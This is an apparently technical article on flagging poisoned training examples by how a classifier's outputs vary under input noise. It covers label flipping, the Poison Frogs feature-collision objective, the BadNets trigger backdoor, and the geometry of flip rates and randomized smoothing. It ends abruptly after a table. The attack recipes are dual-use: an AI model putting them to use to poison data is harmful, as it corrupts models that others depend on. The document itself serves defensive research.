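# Flagging suspect training examples by their proximity to a decision boundary, using output variability under input noise

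## Poisoned training data, decision boundaries and the noise test

In a data poisoning attack, the attacker adds or alters training examples so that the trained model makes mistakes that suit the attacker. Such attacks are possible because many developers train on data they do not control, such as web pages, user reports and the work of anonymous annotators. *Machine Learning Security Against Data Poisoning* gives the example of a company whose competitor floods a customer with spam that mentions the company's name. The spam filter learns to treat the name as a sign of spam, and the company's promotional emails stop reaching the customer.

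Some defenses try to find poisoned examples before the final round of training. The defender runs a classifier many times on slightly noisy copies of each training example and records how much the answers vary. This variation helps indicate how far the example lies from the decision boundary, where the classifier's answer changes, and an unusual value can mark the example as suspect. Researchers disagree about whether to flag examples close to the boundary or those whose answers hardly change.

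### Classifiers, boundaries and distance

A classifier assigns an input to one of a fixed set of classes. The input is a list of numbers. A handwritten digit in MNIST, a standard image collection, is represented by 784 pixel values, and an email in the Spambase dataset by 57 measurements, such as how often certain words occur. Each example is therefore a point in a space with one dimension per number. A neural network computes a raw score for each class, and a last step, the softmax, turns the scores into probabilities that add up to one. The predicted class is the one with the highest probability (Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg, *BadNets*, 2017). If a road-sign classifier gives 0.70 to "stop", 0.20 to "speed limit" and 0.10 to "warning", it predicts "stop", and these probabilities can shift a good deal before the predicted class changes.

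The decision boundary is the set of inputs at which the predicted class changes. *On the Decompositionality of Neural Networks* (2026) defines a point x as lying on the boundary between classes i and j if every neighborhood of x, however small, contains an input x′ such that one of the two points is in class i and the other in class j, according to the classifier. The full boundary of a classifier with many classes is the union of these pairwise boundaries. It usually has one dimension fewer than the input space, so it is a curve if each input consists of two numbers. *Understanding the geometry of deep learning with decision boundary volume* (2026) states that this holds with probability 1 for two-class feedforward networks with smooth activation functions, trained by gradient descent from random starting weights.

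Distance to the boundary means the length of the smallest change to an input that changes its predicted class. In symbols, it is the smallest ‖δ‖ for which x + δ and x get different predictions, where ‖δ‖ is ordinary straight-line length. For a linear classifier, which separates two classes by the sign of w·x + b, the boundary is flat and there is a closed formula, which *The Geometric Structure of Models Learning Sparse Data* (2026) states as a lemma:

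distance = |w·x + b| / ‖w‖

If w = (3, 4), b = −5 and x = (3, 4), then w·x + b = 20 and ‖w‖ = 5, so x is 20/5 = 4 units from the decision boundary. The shortest path to the boundary is parallel to w, from (3, 4) to (0.6, 0.8).

A neural network's boundary is curved, and no such formula exists for it. *DeepFool* (2015) approximates the distance by treating the network as linear around the current point, moving by the step the linear formula gives, and repeating until the predicted class changes. *Fingerprinting Deep Neural Networks for Ownership Protection* (2026) minimizes the same distance with the Carlini–Wagner attack. Such searches give an upper bound, since the boundary can be no farther away than a change that switches the class, but they may miss a shorter change.

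The definition of an example's distance to the decision boundary does not use the example's label. An image of a 7 mislabeled "1" may be far from any boundary, in the region where the model predicts 7. The distance also depends on the model, so retraining on different data can change it.

### Label flipping, feature collision and backdoors

*Wild Patterns Reloaded* (Cinà, Grosse and colleagues, 2022), a survey of more than 100 papers, sorts poisoning attacks partly by whether the attacker changes the label, the input, or both.

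Label flipping changes an example's label and leaves its input alone. In an example from *Timber! Poisoning Decision Trees* (2024), an attacker opens a mailbox and reports spam as legitimate mail, so a filter trained on user reports learns from wrong labels. The damage depends on how carefully the attacker chooses which labels to flip and on the type of model. In *Label Sanitization against Label Flipping Poisoning Attacks*, Paudice, Muñoz-González and Lupu (2018) built a greedy attack that tries flipping each remaining label in turn, retrains, and keeps the flip that does the most damage on held-out data. With 20% of the labels flipped, a linear classifier's error rose by a factor of 4.5 on Spambase and 6.0 on telling the digit 1 from 7. The training sets had only 100 points, and the attacker knew the data and the learning algorithm, which the researchers describe as a worst case. In *Empirical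 Evaluation of Data Poisoning Attacks in Supervised Learning* (2026), flipping 20% of MNIST labels lowered logistic regression's accuracy by about 7 percentage points, while a random forest, which combines the votes of many decision trees, never lost more than 0.75 points.

Ordinary testing tends to reveal damage on that scale, though *Data Poisoning in Deep Learning* (2025) points out that by then the victim has already paid for the training run. Ordinary testing usually does not reveal the other two attacks.

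In a clean-label attack every poisoned example carries a label that a human checker would approve. The best-known version is feature collision, which Shafahi, Huang and colleagues (2018) introduced in *Poison Frogs! Targeted Clean-Label Poisoning Attacks on Neural Networks*. Suppose the attacker wants the model to take one particular photo of an airplane, the target t, for a frog. The attacker starts from an ordinary frog photo, the base b, and searches for the image x that minimizes

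‖f(x) − f(t)‖² + β‖x − b‖²

Here f(x) is the list of numbers that the network computes in its second-to-last layer, often called the features of x. The first term pulls the poison toward the airplane in feature space. The second keeps it looking like the original frog, and β sets the balance between the two. As Peri, Gupta and colleagues explain in *Deep k-NN Defense Against Clean-label Data Poisoning Attacks* (2019), training then moves the boundary so that the poisoned frogs fall on the frog side, along with the airplane next to them.

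Shafahi and colleagues tested a single poison of this type on a dog-versus-fish task. They kept a pretrained network fixed, retrained only its last layer on 1,800 clean images plus the poison, and repeated this for 1,099 targets. The attack worked every time, and average test accuracy fell by only 0.2% from 99.5%. The setting favored the attacker because the layer had more adjustable weights (2,048) than there were training images, so it could fit every image. When they retrained the whole network, the attack needed about 50 poisons and succeeded at most 60% of the time.

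A backdoor is a learned rule that assigns any input containing a chosen pattern, called the trigger, to the attacker's class. Gu and colleagues pasted a small image, such as a yellow square about the size of a Post-it note, onto training photos of stop signs and labeled them as speed-limit signs. The trained model classified about 90% of stop signs with the yellow square as speed-limit signs, but its average accuracy on clean signs was 89.3%, compared with 90.0% for a model trained without the poisoned photos. They then stuck a real Post-it note on a stop sign near their office, and the model classified it as a speed-limit sign with 95% confidence. Unlike the other two attacks, a backdoor requires the attacker to act again after training, by adding the trigger to the input. The categories overlap slightly because some backdoor attacks also leave every label correct.

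### The noise test, step by step

Lin, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *RPP*, describe a complete version of the noise test for backdoors in image data. Other versions change the noise or the score, but the procedure is much the same:

1. Train a preliminary model on the suspect data, poison included. A short training run is enough if the model reaches acceptable accuracy.
2. Make several noisy copies of each training example by adding an independent random number to every coordinate. The numbers come from a normal distribution with mean zero, and its standard deviation is the noise scale, σ.
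3. Run the model on the original and on the copies, and turn the differences into a score.
4. Compare the score with a threshold, and flag the example if it falls on the suspicious side.
5. Remove, relabel or inspect whatever has a flag, and train the final model.

The simplest score is the flip rate, the share of noisy copies whose predicted class differs from the prediction without noise. Lin and colleagues instead find the largest change in any class probability for each copy, then average these changes over the copies. Suppose the model gives an image the probabilities (0.90, 0.07, 0.03), and gives three noisy copies (0.85, 0.10, 0.05), (0.60, 0.35, 0.05) and (0.40, 0.55, 0.05). The largest changes are 0.05, 0.30 and 0.50, which average to 0.28. Only the last copy has a new predicted class, so the flip rate is one third. The probability score includes changes that leave the predicted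 class the same, which helps if the defender can run only a few copies. Lin and colleagues used three per image in their main experiments.

*SINVAD* (2020), a study of how to generate test images for neural networks, uses a related score. It disturbs the network rather than the input, by switching off random neurons (dropout), and adds up the resulting spread in the class probabilities. The probabilities varied much more for images generated to be hard to classify than for ordinary test images. *SINVAD* treats this as a sign that the hard images lie near a decision boundary. The noise test relies on the same intuition, although adding noise to pixels is a different disturbance from switching off neurons.

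For step 5, the defender can use methods from detectors that rely on other scores. Peri and colleagues drop flagged examples before training. Paudice and colleagues give a suspicious example the most common label among its nearest neighbors. In *Protecting machine learning from poisoning attacks*, Bena, Anisetti and colleagues (2025) keep every example and its original label, because a filter also throws out good data. They use each example's risk to decide which of several models will train on it, then combine the models' predictions by vote.

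Cinà and colleagues list four things a defender may have: the training data, a separate clean dataset, control over training, and access to the model's internal parameters. The noise test needs the training data and the outputs of a model trained on it, but not access to the model's parameters. Many versions also need a calibration set, a small set of examples that the defender trusts to be clean and uses to choose the threshold. Lin and colleagues typically use 100 such images, drawn from the same distribution as the training data. A company that can check 100 photos by hand can easily meet this requirement, but not every defender can. Bena and colleagues assume a defender who has no clean data and does not know whether an attack has taken place.

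The preliminary model is trained on data that includes the poisoned examples it is meant to help find. For backdoors this is deliberate, because a model that has not learned the trigger would not be expected to respond differently to triggered images. Training on the poison also gives the attacker some influence over the decision boundary the defender measures against.

### Two opposite hypotheses

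One hypothesis is that poisoned examples lie unusually close to a decision boundary. Mauri, Apolloni and Damiani (2023), in *Robust ML model ensembles via risk-driven anti-clustering of training data*, derive it from the attacker's choices. Their attacker can flip labels but does not know which model the victim will train, and so trains a simple linear model as a stand-in. The training points closest to that model's boundary determine where the boundary lies, so flipping the label of one can move it. A wrong label is also less conspicuous there, where the classes meet. Bena and colleagues use the same idea in one of their risk indicators, which assigns higher risk to examples closer to the boundary. On this view, a defender who uses noise should flag examples whose outputs vary widely under it.

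Lin and colleagues start from the opposite hypothesis, that poisoned examples are unusually stable under noise. An attacker designs a trigger to work reliably, so a triggered image should keep its predicted class, and nearly the same probabilities, when noise is added. A clean image depends on natural features that no one has deliberately reinforced, so its probabilities should move more. Their detector therefore flags examples whose score is at or below the threshold.

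Researchers disagree about where flipped points lie, so it is not safe to assume that label flipping always goes with nearness to the boundary and backdoors with stability. Paudice and colleagues expect an aggressive attacker to flip points *far* from the boundary, where each wrong label does the most harm. Their attacker knows the victim's learning algorithm and wants maximum damage, while the attacker in Mauri and colleagues' work has less information and some interest in staying hidden.

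The two groups also tend to measure different things. Studies that flag examples near a boundary mostly compute the distance directly, often to the boundary of a linear helper model, while most noise-based detectors of image backdoors flag examples whose outputs stay stable. A good result for one pairing of measurement and flagging rule is little evidence that another pairing would work. For example, if a direct distance calculation finds flipped labels near a boundary, that doesn't show that a test using noisy copies would have found them too.

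### Hits, false alarms and kinds of evidence

A detector's true positive rate is the share of poisoned examples that it flags, and its false positive rate is the share of clean examples that it flags. Because poison is usually rare, even a low false positive rate can produce more false alarms than correct flags. For example, in a training set of 50,000 examples, 500 of them poisoned, a detector with a true positive rate of 95% and a false positive rate of 5% flags 475 poisoned examples and 2,475 clean ones, so about five flags in six are false alarms. That may be acceptable to a defender who has data to spare and deletes whatever the detector flags, but it creates a lot of work if someone has to inspect each flagged example by hand.

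Four kinds of evidence bear on the two hypotheses. Theoretical work shows what variability implies about distance when the boundary has a known shape. For example, with a flat boundary and normally distributed noise, the flip rate depends only on the ratio of distance to σ. Measurements on trained networks test whether real boundaries behave that way. In detection experiments, researchers plant poison and count how much of it the detector flags. In stress tests, they change the noise, the data or the attack until the signal weakens. It makes sense to take the evidence in that order because a detection rate is hard to interpret without knowing what the score measures.

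## Theory: how variability under noise measures distance to a boundary

If the boundary is flat and the noise is normally distributed, a defender can calculate an example's distance to the boundary from its flip rate, or the flip rate from the distance, but in general neither determines the other.

### A single flat boundary

Take a linear classifier with score w·x + b and an example at distance d from its boundary. Adding noise ε, with standard deviation σ in every coordinate, changes the score by w·ε. This is a weighted sum of independent normal numbers, so it is also normal, with mean zero and standard deviation σ‖w‖. Dividing by ‖w‖ converts scores into distances. The noisy copy therefore lies d + σZ from the boundary, where Z is a standard normal number (mean 0, standard deviation 1) and a negative result means that the copy has crossed to the other side. That happens when Z is below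 −d/σ, so

flip rate = Φ(−d/σ)

where Φ(t) is the probability that Z falls below t. Solving for d gives

d = σΦ⁻¹(1 − flip rate)

*Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter, 2019) and *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise* (Ford, Gilmer and colleagues, 2019) both give versions of this relation.

The point (3, 4) in the earlier example was 4 units from its boundary. Noise with σ = 8 would flip its predicted class on 30.9% of copies, σ = 4 on 15.9%, and σ = 2 on 2.3%. A flip rate is therefore hard to interpret without the noise scale.

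| Distance (d/σ) | Flip rate | Variance of the vote |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.500 | 0.250 |
| 0.5 | 0.309 | 0.213 |
| 1 | 0.159 | 0.133 |
| 2 | 0.023 | 0.022 |

The last column counts each copy as 1 if it flips and 0 otherwise. If p is the flip rate, the variance of this vote is p(1 − p), which peaks at 1/4 on the boundary. A flat boundary never produces a flip rate above one half, so ranking examples by flip rate or by variance gives the same order. A measured flip rate well above one half is evidence that the boundary is not flat. It means most of the example's surroundings belong to another class, as might happen around an isolated poisoned example.

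With more than two classes, noise can cross several boundaries. *Characterizing Data Point Vulnerability via Average-Case Robustness* (Han, Srinivas and Lakkaraju, 2023) gives the exact flip rate for linear classifiers with any number of classes. The rate depends on the angles between the boundaries, because adding the separate crossing probabilities would count some copies twice. Suppose an example lies σ away from each of two boundaries that meet at right angles. A copy keeps its class with probability 0.841 × 0.841 = 0.708, so the flip rate is 0.292. From that rate, the two-class formula would give a distance of 0.55σ instead of the true σ. For linear classifiers, the error is always an underestimate, since an extra boundary can only add flips.

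The formula also assumes equal noise in every coordinate, which is reasonable for pixels but less so for tables whose columns have different units. Levene and Harris (2026), in *Robustness of neural networks to random noise perturbations of their inputs*, scale the noise to each numeric column's standard deviation and leave categories such as gender unchanged. If coordinate j has noise scale σⱼ, the standard deviation of the change in score is the square root of the sum of wⱼ²σⱼ², which replaces σ‖w‖ in the derivation. In the earlier example, noise scales of 1 and 0.1 put the point 20/3.03 = 6.6 noise units from the boundary, compared with 4 if both scales are 1. *Robustness of classifiers to uniform ℓ_p and Gaussian noise* (2018) has a similar theorem that gives upper and lower bounds on the amount of unequal noise that flips a linear classifier.

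Han and colleagues use the central limit theorem to show that many other kinds of independent noise give the same flip rate in high dimensions, as long as no small group of coordinates dominates the sum w·ε.

A smooth curved boundary is nearly flat at close range. In a related result, Zhang, Shen and colleagues (2026) prove in *Boundary Mass in Feature Space as a Label-Budget Diagnostic for Representations* that the share of examples within a small distance t of such a boundary is a constant times t, with curvature affecting only a remainder of order t². Close to the boundary, halving the distance at which a defender flags examples therefore roughly halves the number flagged, including clean ones.

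### How many noisy copies the estimate needs

A defender observes the number of flips among n copies, not the flip rate itself. The observed share has a standard error of √(p(1 − p)/n). To convert this into an error in distance, divide it by the height of the standard normal curve at d/σ, written φ(d/σ), and multiply by σ:

standard error of d ≈ σ√(p(1 − p)/n) / φ(d/σ)

With 100 copies and d = σ, the standard error is 0.0365σ/0.242, or about 0.15σ, so the estimate will usually fall between 0.7σ and 1.3σ. The standard error is 0.13σ at a distance of 0.5σ and 0.28σ at a distance of 2σ, where flips are rare. Halving any of these errors takes four times as many copies.

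If no copy flips, the defender learns only a lower bound on the distance. Cohen and colleagues use the fact that, after n copies without a flip, the true share that keep their class is at least α^(1/n) with confidence 1 − α. For 100 copies and 95% confidence, the share is at least 0.9705, so d is greater than about 1.9σ. The example could be 2σ or 200σ from the boundary. A thousand copies without a flip raise the bound only to about 2.7σ, and ten thousand raise it to 3.4σ. Cohen and colleagues estimate that establishing 4σ with 99.9% confidence takes roughly 100,000 copies.

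This is a bigger problem for defenders who flag stable examples than for those who flag examples near the boundary. Examples near the boundary flip often, so a modest number of copies can be enough to tell them apart. Two very stable examples may both produce no flips, even if one is much farther from the boundary.

Lin and colleagues used three copies per image in their main experiments, so the vote share can only be 0, 1/3, 2/3 or 1. An example exactly on a flat boundary keeps its class on all three copies one time in eight, and an example at distance σ does so 60% of the time. With a simple vote, many close examples would therefore be indistinguishable from distant ones.

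Using more copies can take a lot of computing time. Han and colleagues found that flip rates for convolutional networks, a common type of image classifier, took about 10,000 copies per example to settle. Cohen and colleagues used 100,000 copies per image, which took 15 seconds on a graphics card for each image in CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photos. At that speed, a training set of 50,000 images would take almost nine days on one card.

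### Slope and distance

A continuous score gets more out of each copy than a vote does, but its spread is not a measure of distance. Let g(x) be the raw score of the predicted class minus the raw score of the runner-up, so that the boundary between the two classes lies where g = 0. Over a short range g is almost linear, and the length of its gradient, ‖∇g‖, is its steepest slope. It follows that

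spread of g under noise ≈ σ‖∇g‖

distance to the boundary ≈ |g| / ‖∇g‖

Similarly, someone taking small random steps on a hillside above a lake can tell how steep the hill is from how much their altitude changes. They also need their height above the water to work out how far away the shore is.

Panahi, Nazerian and Pezeshki (2026), in *Dynamics to decision*, call the second quantity the linear robustness radius. Dividing the mean of g by its spread gives |g|/(σ‖∇g‖), which is approximately d/σ because the slope cancels. Han and colleagues use this ratio in their flip-rate formula and calculate the slope directly from the network.

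Suppose two examples have the values below and the noise scale is 0.1.

| | Example A | Example B |
|---|---|---|
| Score difference g | 1 | 10 |
| Slope of g | 1 | 5 |
| Distance to the boundary | 1 | 2 |
| Spread of g | 0.1 | 0.5 |
| Mean of g divided by its spread | 10 | 20 |
| Spread of the top probability | about 0.02 | about 0.00003 |

A is half as far from the boundary as B, but its score varies only a fifth as much. A defender who assumes that examples with higher spread are nearer the boundary would therefore pick B. Ranking by the ratio correctly places A nearer.

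The ratio also gives a more precise estimate than a vote from the same number of copies. If g is normally distributed under the noise, a ratio r estimated from n copies has a standard error of about √((1 + r²/2)/n). At a distance of 2σ and with 100 copies, this gives an error of 0.17σ, compared with 0.28σ for the vote. At 4σ the ratio still gives an estimate, with an error of 0.3σ, while a vote would almost certainly record no flips. However, none of the copies has then reached the boundary, so the estimate depends on the assumption that g stays linear all the way there. For boundaries given by a quadratic formula, Han and colleagues prove an error bound that grows with both the noise scale and the curvature. They reduce the error by averaging g and its gradient over noisy copies, and this version settled after about five copies. It needs gradients, so a defender who can see only the model's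 outputs cannot use it.

How misleading the spread is depends on the score and on how the network was trained. Panahi and colleagues analyze two equally common classes whose inputs follow round normal distributions of the same width. A classifier trained to perfection with cross-entropy, the usual loss function, has the raw score αr, where r is the signed distance to the boundary and α is a constant. The slope is α everywhere, so the spread of this score contains no information about distance. The probability calculated from the same score has slope

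(α/4) sech²(αr/2)

where sech² is a bell-shaped function that equals 1 at zero. The slope therefore peaks on the boundary. It has dropped to 42% of its peak when the top probability is 0.88, and to 1% when the top probability is 0.998. If squared error replaces cross-entropy, the raw score is also steepest on the boundary. All three scores have the same boundary, but only two of them vary more near it.

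The pattern can fail even for probabilities when there are three classes. Panahi and colleagues consider a symmetric case where two classes tie for first place, each with probability a. If a is above about 0.379, sensitivity is highest on the boundary and falls on either side. Below that value, the third class is nearly tied as well, and sensitivity is *lowest* on the boundary, so the output becomes more variable as an example starts to move away. A small trained network behaved as predicted at a = 0.35 and a = 0.40.

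Variability inside the network is an even less reliable measure of distance to the boundary, because hidden layers can respond strongly to changes that the last layer discards. Panahi and colleagues constructed an example in which hidden-layer sensitivity rises from 1.01 on the boundary to 2.04 one unit away, while the part that affects the decision falls from 1 to 0.42. They also trained a small network on a standard two-class toy problem, and about 19% of the test points they assessed had higher hidden-layer sensitivity than the nearest point on the boundary.

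Variability under noise added to the outputs, instead of the input, reflects the gap between the raw scores rather than the distance to the boundary. *On the Structure of Floating-Point Noise in Batch-Invariant GPU Matrix Multiplication* (2025) studies the tiny differences that appear when a graphics card repeats the same calculation, and as a baseline it models them as normally distributed noise on the raw scores. Under that model, the chance of a flip depends on the gap and the noise level, but not on how steeply the scores change with the input. B's gap is ten times A's, though B is only twice as far from the boundary. Multiplying all of a classifier's raw scores by ten would make every gap ten times as large without moving the boundary.

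### How saturated probabilities hide variation

The order of A and B in the last row of the table is the opposite of their order in the row for the spread of g. B's raw score varies five times as much as A's, but its top probability barely changes. With two classes, a small change in g changes the top probability p by p(1 − p) times that amount. This multiplier is about 0.2 for A, where p is 0.73, and less than 0.00005 for B, where p is 0.99995.

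Researchers call this saturation. *Softmax is not Enough (for Adaptive Conformal Classification)* (2026) notes that once the top probability passes about 0.99, an example at distance d and another at distance 10d get practically the same score. Rounding can remove the remaining difference. Once the computer has rounded the largest probability to exactly one, raising the corresponding raw score has no further effect (*How the Softmax Output is Misleading*, 2018). In ordinary 32-bit arithmetic with two classes, the probability rounds to one when g reaches about 17.

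Saturation suppresses variation far from the boundary, which helps a defender who wants to find examples near it. It is more of a problem for a defender who flags stable examples, because a clean image that the model classifies very confidently may score close to zero, just like an image with a trigger. The defender then has to separate the two within a very narrow range. Larger noise can help by pushing some copies across the boundary. A saturated probability then jumps from nearly one to nearly zero, so the score behaves much like a vote and has the same kind of sampling error.

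### What randomized smoothing guarantees

Vote shares can also support a guarantee that does not assume a flat boundary. Randomized smoothing turns any classifier into a new one, called the smoothed classifier, which predicts whichever class the original classifier assigns most often to noisy copies of the input. Suppose the most common class has a probability of at least p_A under the noise, and every other class has a probability of at most p_B. Cohen and colleagues prove that the smoothed classifier's prediction stays the same for every change to the input shorter than

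R = (σ/2)(Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B))

With two classes this simplifies to σΦ⁻¹(p_A). If 84.1% of copies vote for the winning class, the certified radius is σ.

The proof bounds how quickly the winning class can lose votes as the input moves. Among all classifiers that give this class a share p_A of the votes at the starting point, the share falls most for one with a flat boundary perpendicular to the movement. Moving a distance s lowers that classifier's share to Φ(Φ⁻¹(p_A) − s/σ), which stays above one half as long as s is less than σΦ⁻¹(p_A). The winning class therefore keeps its majority within this radius for all the other classifiers too. Cohen and colleagues also show that nobody can certify a larger radius from the vote shares alone.

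The radius R applies to the smoothed classifier. For a linear classifier with two classes, smoothing leaves every prediction unchanged, and R equals the true distance to the boundary. For other classifiers, R can differ greatly from the original classifier's distance to the boundary. Suppose a slab of another class, 0.001σ thick, lies 0.1σ from an example. At most about 0.04% of noisy copies land in it. If the remaining copies all keep their class, the certified radius is about 3.3σ, even though the original classifier changes its prediction at 0.1σ.

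A small certified radius does not prove that a boundary is nearby either. In a version of a one-dimensional example from Cohen and colleagues, with σ = 1, the classifier predicts "blue" between −0.61 and 0.61 and "red" everywhere else. An input of 0 is blue and lies 0.61 from the boundary, but 54% of its noisy copies are red. The smoothed classifier predicts red there and everywhere else, so no change to the input would alter its prediction, yet the theorem certifies a radius of only about 0.1.

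Ford and colleagues use a different theorem, the Gaussian isoperimetric inequality, which does apply to the original classifier. If the classifier misclassifies a fraction μ of the noisy copies of an image, and μ is below one half, then at least half of the copies lie within σΦ⁻¹(1 − μ) of a misclassified input. At an error rate of 2.3%, for example, at least half of the copies lie within 2σ of an error. This bound holds for boundaries of any shape, but it applies to the noisy copies, and the clean image may be farther from an error than they are.

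Smoothing has two more limits, which Rosenfeld (2020) stresses in *Generalizing randomized smoothing for pointwise-certified defenses to data poisoning attacks*. The guarantee holds only with high probability, because the defender must estimate the vote shares from a sample, and it ensures that the prediction is constant, not that it is correct. A mislabeled training image could therefore have a large certified radius for the wrong class. Rosenfeld also uses smoothing directly against poisoning, by adding random noise to the training labels. This can certify that an attacker who flipped up to a given number of labels could not have changed a particular prediction. When the task was to distinguish the digit 1 from 7, an undefended network did worse than chance once 4% of the labels were flipped, while the smoothed classifier had a certified accuracy of 75%. The method protects predictions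 but does not identify which labels the attacker flipped.

### Noise in many dimensions

The flip-rate formula does not depend on the input's dimension D, even though the total length of the noise grows with D. The squared length is a sum of D terms that each average σ², so the length is about σ√D. But if the boundary is flat, only the component of the noise perpendicular to it can cause a flip, and that component is normally distributed with standard deviation σ for any D. The rest of the noise moves the input parallel to the boundary.

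Ford and colleagues give the example of a linear model that misclassifies 1% of an input's noisy copies at σ = 0.1. The nearest error is then 0.23 from the original input. In three dimensions, a typical copy is 0.17 from the original, closer than the nearest error. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 coordinates, so a typical copy is 5.54 away, more than 20 times as far as the nearest error, even though the model still classifies 99% of the copies correctly.

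Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard (2016), in *Robustness of classifiers*, study the same effect by moving along a single random direction until the class changes. For linear classifiers, the distance moved is typically of the order of √D times the shortest distance to the boundary, because a random direction has only about 1/√D of its length at right angles to the boundary. In Ford and colleagues' example this comes to about 13 units. Noise of length 5.54 crosses the boundary only if it points toward it about 2.3 times as directly as usual, which is true of 1% of copies. The same geometry explains an observation in *Optimism in the Face of Adversity* (2020), a review of robustness research, that in most random cross-sections of image space a neural network's boundary looks far from a typical image, even if a short, carefully chosen change would cross it.

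A defender should therefore compare σ with the distances of interest, not with the total length of the noise. If a defender wants to detect boundaries at distance d and picks noise of total length d, each coordinate has σ = d/√D. A CIFAR-10 image at that distance then has a flip rate of Φ(−55), which is effectively zero. Papers also define σ differently. In their error bounds, Han and colleagues use a variance of σ²/D per coordinate, which makes σ the total length of the noise, so a value copied from one paper to another could be wrong by a factor of √D.

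The assumption of a flat boundary is harder to justify in high dimensions. To detect an error 0.23 away, the noise test has to sample the classifier at points more than 5 units away, and the boundary may bend a good deal over that range. Fawzi and colleagues extend their result to curved boundaries, but only if the curvature multiplied by the distance is smaller than a constant divided by D, so the boundary has to be flatter as the number of coordinates D grows.

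The noisy copies may also look unlike anything the model has learned from. Cohen and colleagues note that at moderately high noise scales, noisy versions of natural images hardly overlap with natural images, so they train their classifiers on noisy images. A preliminary model trained only on the original images may sometimes flip its prediction because the noise is unfamiliar, even when the clean example is far from any boundary.

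## Theory: where training puts the boundary around a poisoned example

The formulas above take the boundary as given. But the preliminary model has trained on the poison, and how it fits a poisoned example affects that example's distance from the boundary. Flipped labels, feature collisions and triggers change the boundary in different ways, so output variability under noise can be high for some poisoned examples and low for others.

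### A flipped label among clean neighbors

Suppose an attacker flips the label of one training example, all its neighbors keep their correct labels, and the model fits every label. The predicted class must change somewhere between the flipped example and its nearest neighbor, so the flipped example sits in a small pocket inside the other class. A simple formula for a round pocket is

f(r) = 1 − 2exp(−r²/2ℓ²)

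Here r is the distance from the flipped example, and ℓ sets the width of the pocket. The model predicts the flipped label where the score f is negative and the neighbors' class where it is positive. The score is −1 at the flipped example and approaches 1 far away. It crosses zero where the exponential equals one half, so the boundary lies at r = ℓ√(2 ln 2), or about 1.18ℓ, in every direction.

If each input consists of only two numbers, noise with σ = ℓ moves half of the copies out of the pocket. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 numbers, so a typical copy is about 55σ from the original, and most copies leave the pocket once σ exceeds about 0.02ℓ. The change is abrupt because the length of the noise varies little in so many dimensions. Only 0.2% of copies flip to the neighbors' class at σ = 0.0205ℓ, but 99.6% do at σ = 0.022ℓ. For a flat boundary 1.18ℓ away, the flip-rate formula predicts practically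 no flips at either noise scale. The formula doesn't apply here because the boundary surrounds the example, so the whole length of the noise matters, not just its component in one direction.

Distance and flip rate can therefore rank examples differently. A clean neighbor 2ℓ from the flipped example is 0.82ℓ from the edge of the pocket, so it is closer to the boundary than the flipped example is. But in 3,072 dimensions random noise almost never carries the neighbor into the pocket, and if no other boundary is nearby, its flip rate is close to zero. In this case the noise test correctly flags the flipped example, while a direct distance calculation flags the clean neighbor instead.

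The result also depends on whether the defender compares the copies with the original or with one another. At σ = 0.05ℓ, nearly every copy of the flipped example scores about 0.96, while the original scores −1. The flip rate is therefore close to one, but the variance among the copies is close to zero. A defender who measures only the variance would mistake this example for a very stable one.

In *The Missing Margin*, Theunissen, Mouton and Davel (2023) found that mislabeled training images were much closer to the decision boundary, on average, than correctly labeled images in the same network. They randomly changed 20% of the labels in MNIST and 10% in CIFAR-10, trained networks of various sizes until most of them fitted nearly every label, and searched for the nearest boundary point to each of 10,000 training images. The correctly labeled images were also closer to the boundary than in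 networks trained on clean data. A fitted training example cannot be farther from the boundary than from the nearest fitted example with a different label, and wrong labels reduce that upper limit for many examples on both sides of the boundary.

However, Theunissen and colleagues found small distances to the boundary for images whose pixels they had replaced with random values without changing the label. On CIFAR-10, these distances were similar to those of the mislabeled images. A small distance can therefore indicate an unusual input as well as a wrong label.

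Theory gives less guidance on how wide the pockets should be. *Mind the spikes* (Haas, Holzmüller and colleagues, 2023) studies regression, where the model predicts a number instead of a class. It proves that, for a fixed number of input dimensions, common kernel methods and infinitely wide networks with the standard ReLU activation cannot fit noisy data without lasting damage to their predictions elsewhere, because the spikes around the noisy points are too broad. Adding tiny, rapid fluctuations to the activation function makes the spikes narrow enough to be harmless.

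Paleka and Sanyal (2022), in *A law of adversarial risk, interpolation, and label noise*, show that for points spread evenly over a sphere in a high dimension D, a classifier can in principle fit up to 1.01^D examples, however many are mislabeled, and leave almost no inputs within a small fixed distance of an error. For D = 3,072, that is about 19 trillion examples. But real networks become much more vulnerable to small input changes when they fit label noise, even with the 50,000 training images of MNIST. Paleka and Sanyal suspect that the difference comes from the structure of the data and the kinds of classifier the learning algorithm tends to find. If so, a defender can't work out ℓ from the dimension and the number of examples alone.

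Damaging label flips can start far from a decision boundary. *Outlier-Oriented Poisoning Attack* (Paracha, Arshad and colleagues, 2024) describes an attack that relabels the points farthest from it.

### How feature collision moves the boundary

Training on feature-collision poisons moves the decision boundary until the poisoned frogs and the target airplane are both on the frog side. As Peri and colleagues point out, most of the poisons' nearest neighbors in feature space are airplanes, so the new boundary has to pass between the poisons and those airplanes, which puts it close to the poisons.

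The poison should also lie near the boundary in pixel space for a model that has not yet trained on it. Such a model classifies the original frog b as a frog and the poisoned version x as an airplane, so the boundary must cross the straight line between them. The poison's distance to the boundary is therefore at most ‖x − b‖, which the attacker keeps small so that the image still looks like a frog. In one version of their attack, Shafahi and colleagues changed no pixel by more than 2 steps on a 255-step scale. The flip rate reveals this nearness only if σ is comparable to the distance.

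How a poison affects the boundary depends on which layers are retrained. When Shafahi and colleagues retrained only the last layer, a single poison rotated the boundary in feature space by 23 degrees on average, mostly during the first pass through the data. When they retrained every layer, the boundary rotated by only a fraction of a degree. Instead, the earlier layers changed in a way that moved the single poison back among the ordinary frogs while the target stayed with the airplanes, so the attack failed.

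The 50-poison attack that worked also blended a faint copy of the target into each poison. Training then pulled the target into the frog region along with the poisons. After such an attack succeeds, we have no strong reason to expect the poisons to be near the boundary, because the network has learned features that place them with the other frogs. A defender who scores the data with the fully retrained model may therefore miss a signal that was present in the original model.

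### Strong and weak triggers

A trigger can move an example much farther than its clean version was from the boundary. Take a linear classifier whose scores equal signed distances, with positive scores for the attacker's class. A clean example from another class has a score of −2. A trigger worth 6 moves it to +4, twice as far from the boundary as before. A trigger worth 2.5 moves it to +0.5, four times nearer. Both triggers produce the class the attacker wants, but they have opposite effects on the noise test:

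| Example | Score | Flip rate at σ = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Clean | −2 | 15.9% |
| With a trigger worth 6 | +4 | 2.3% |
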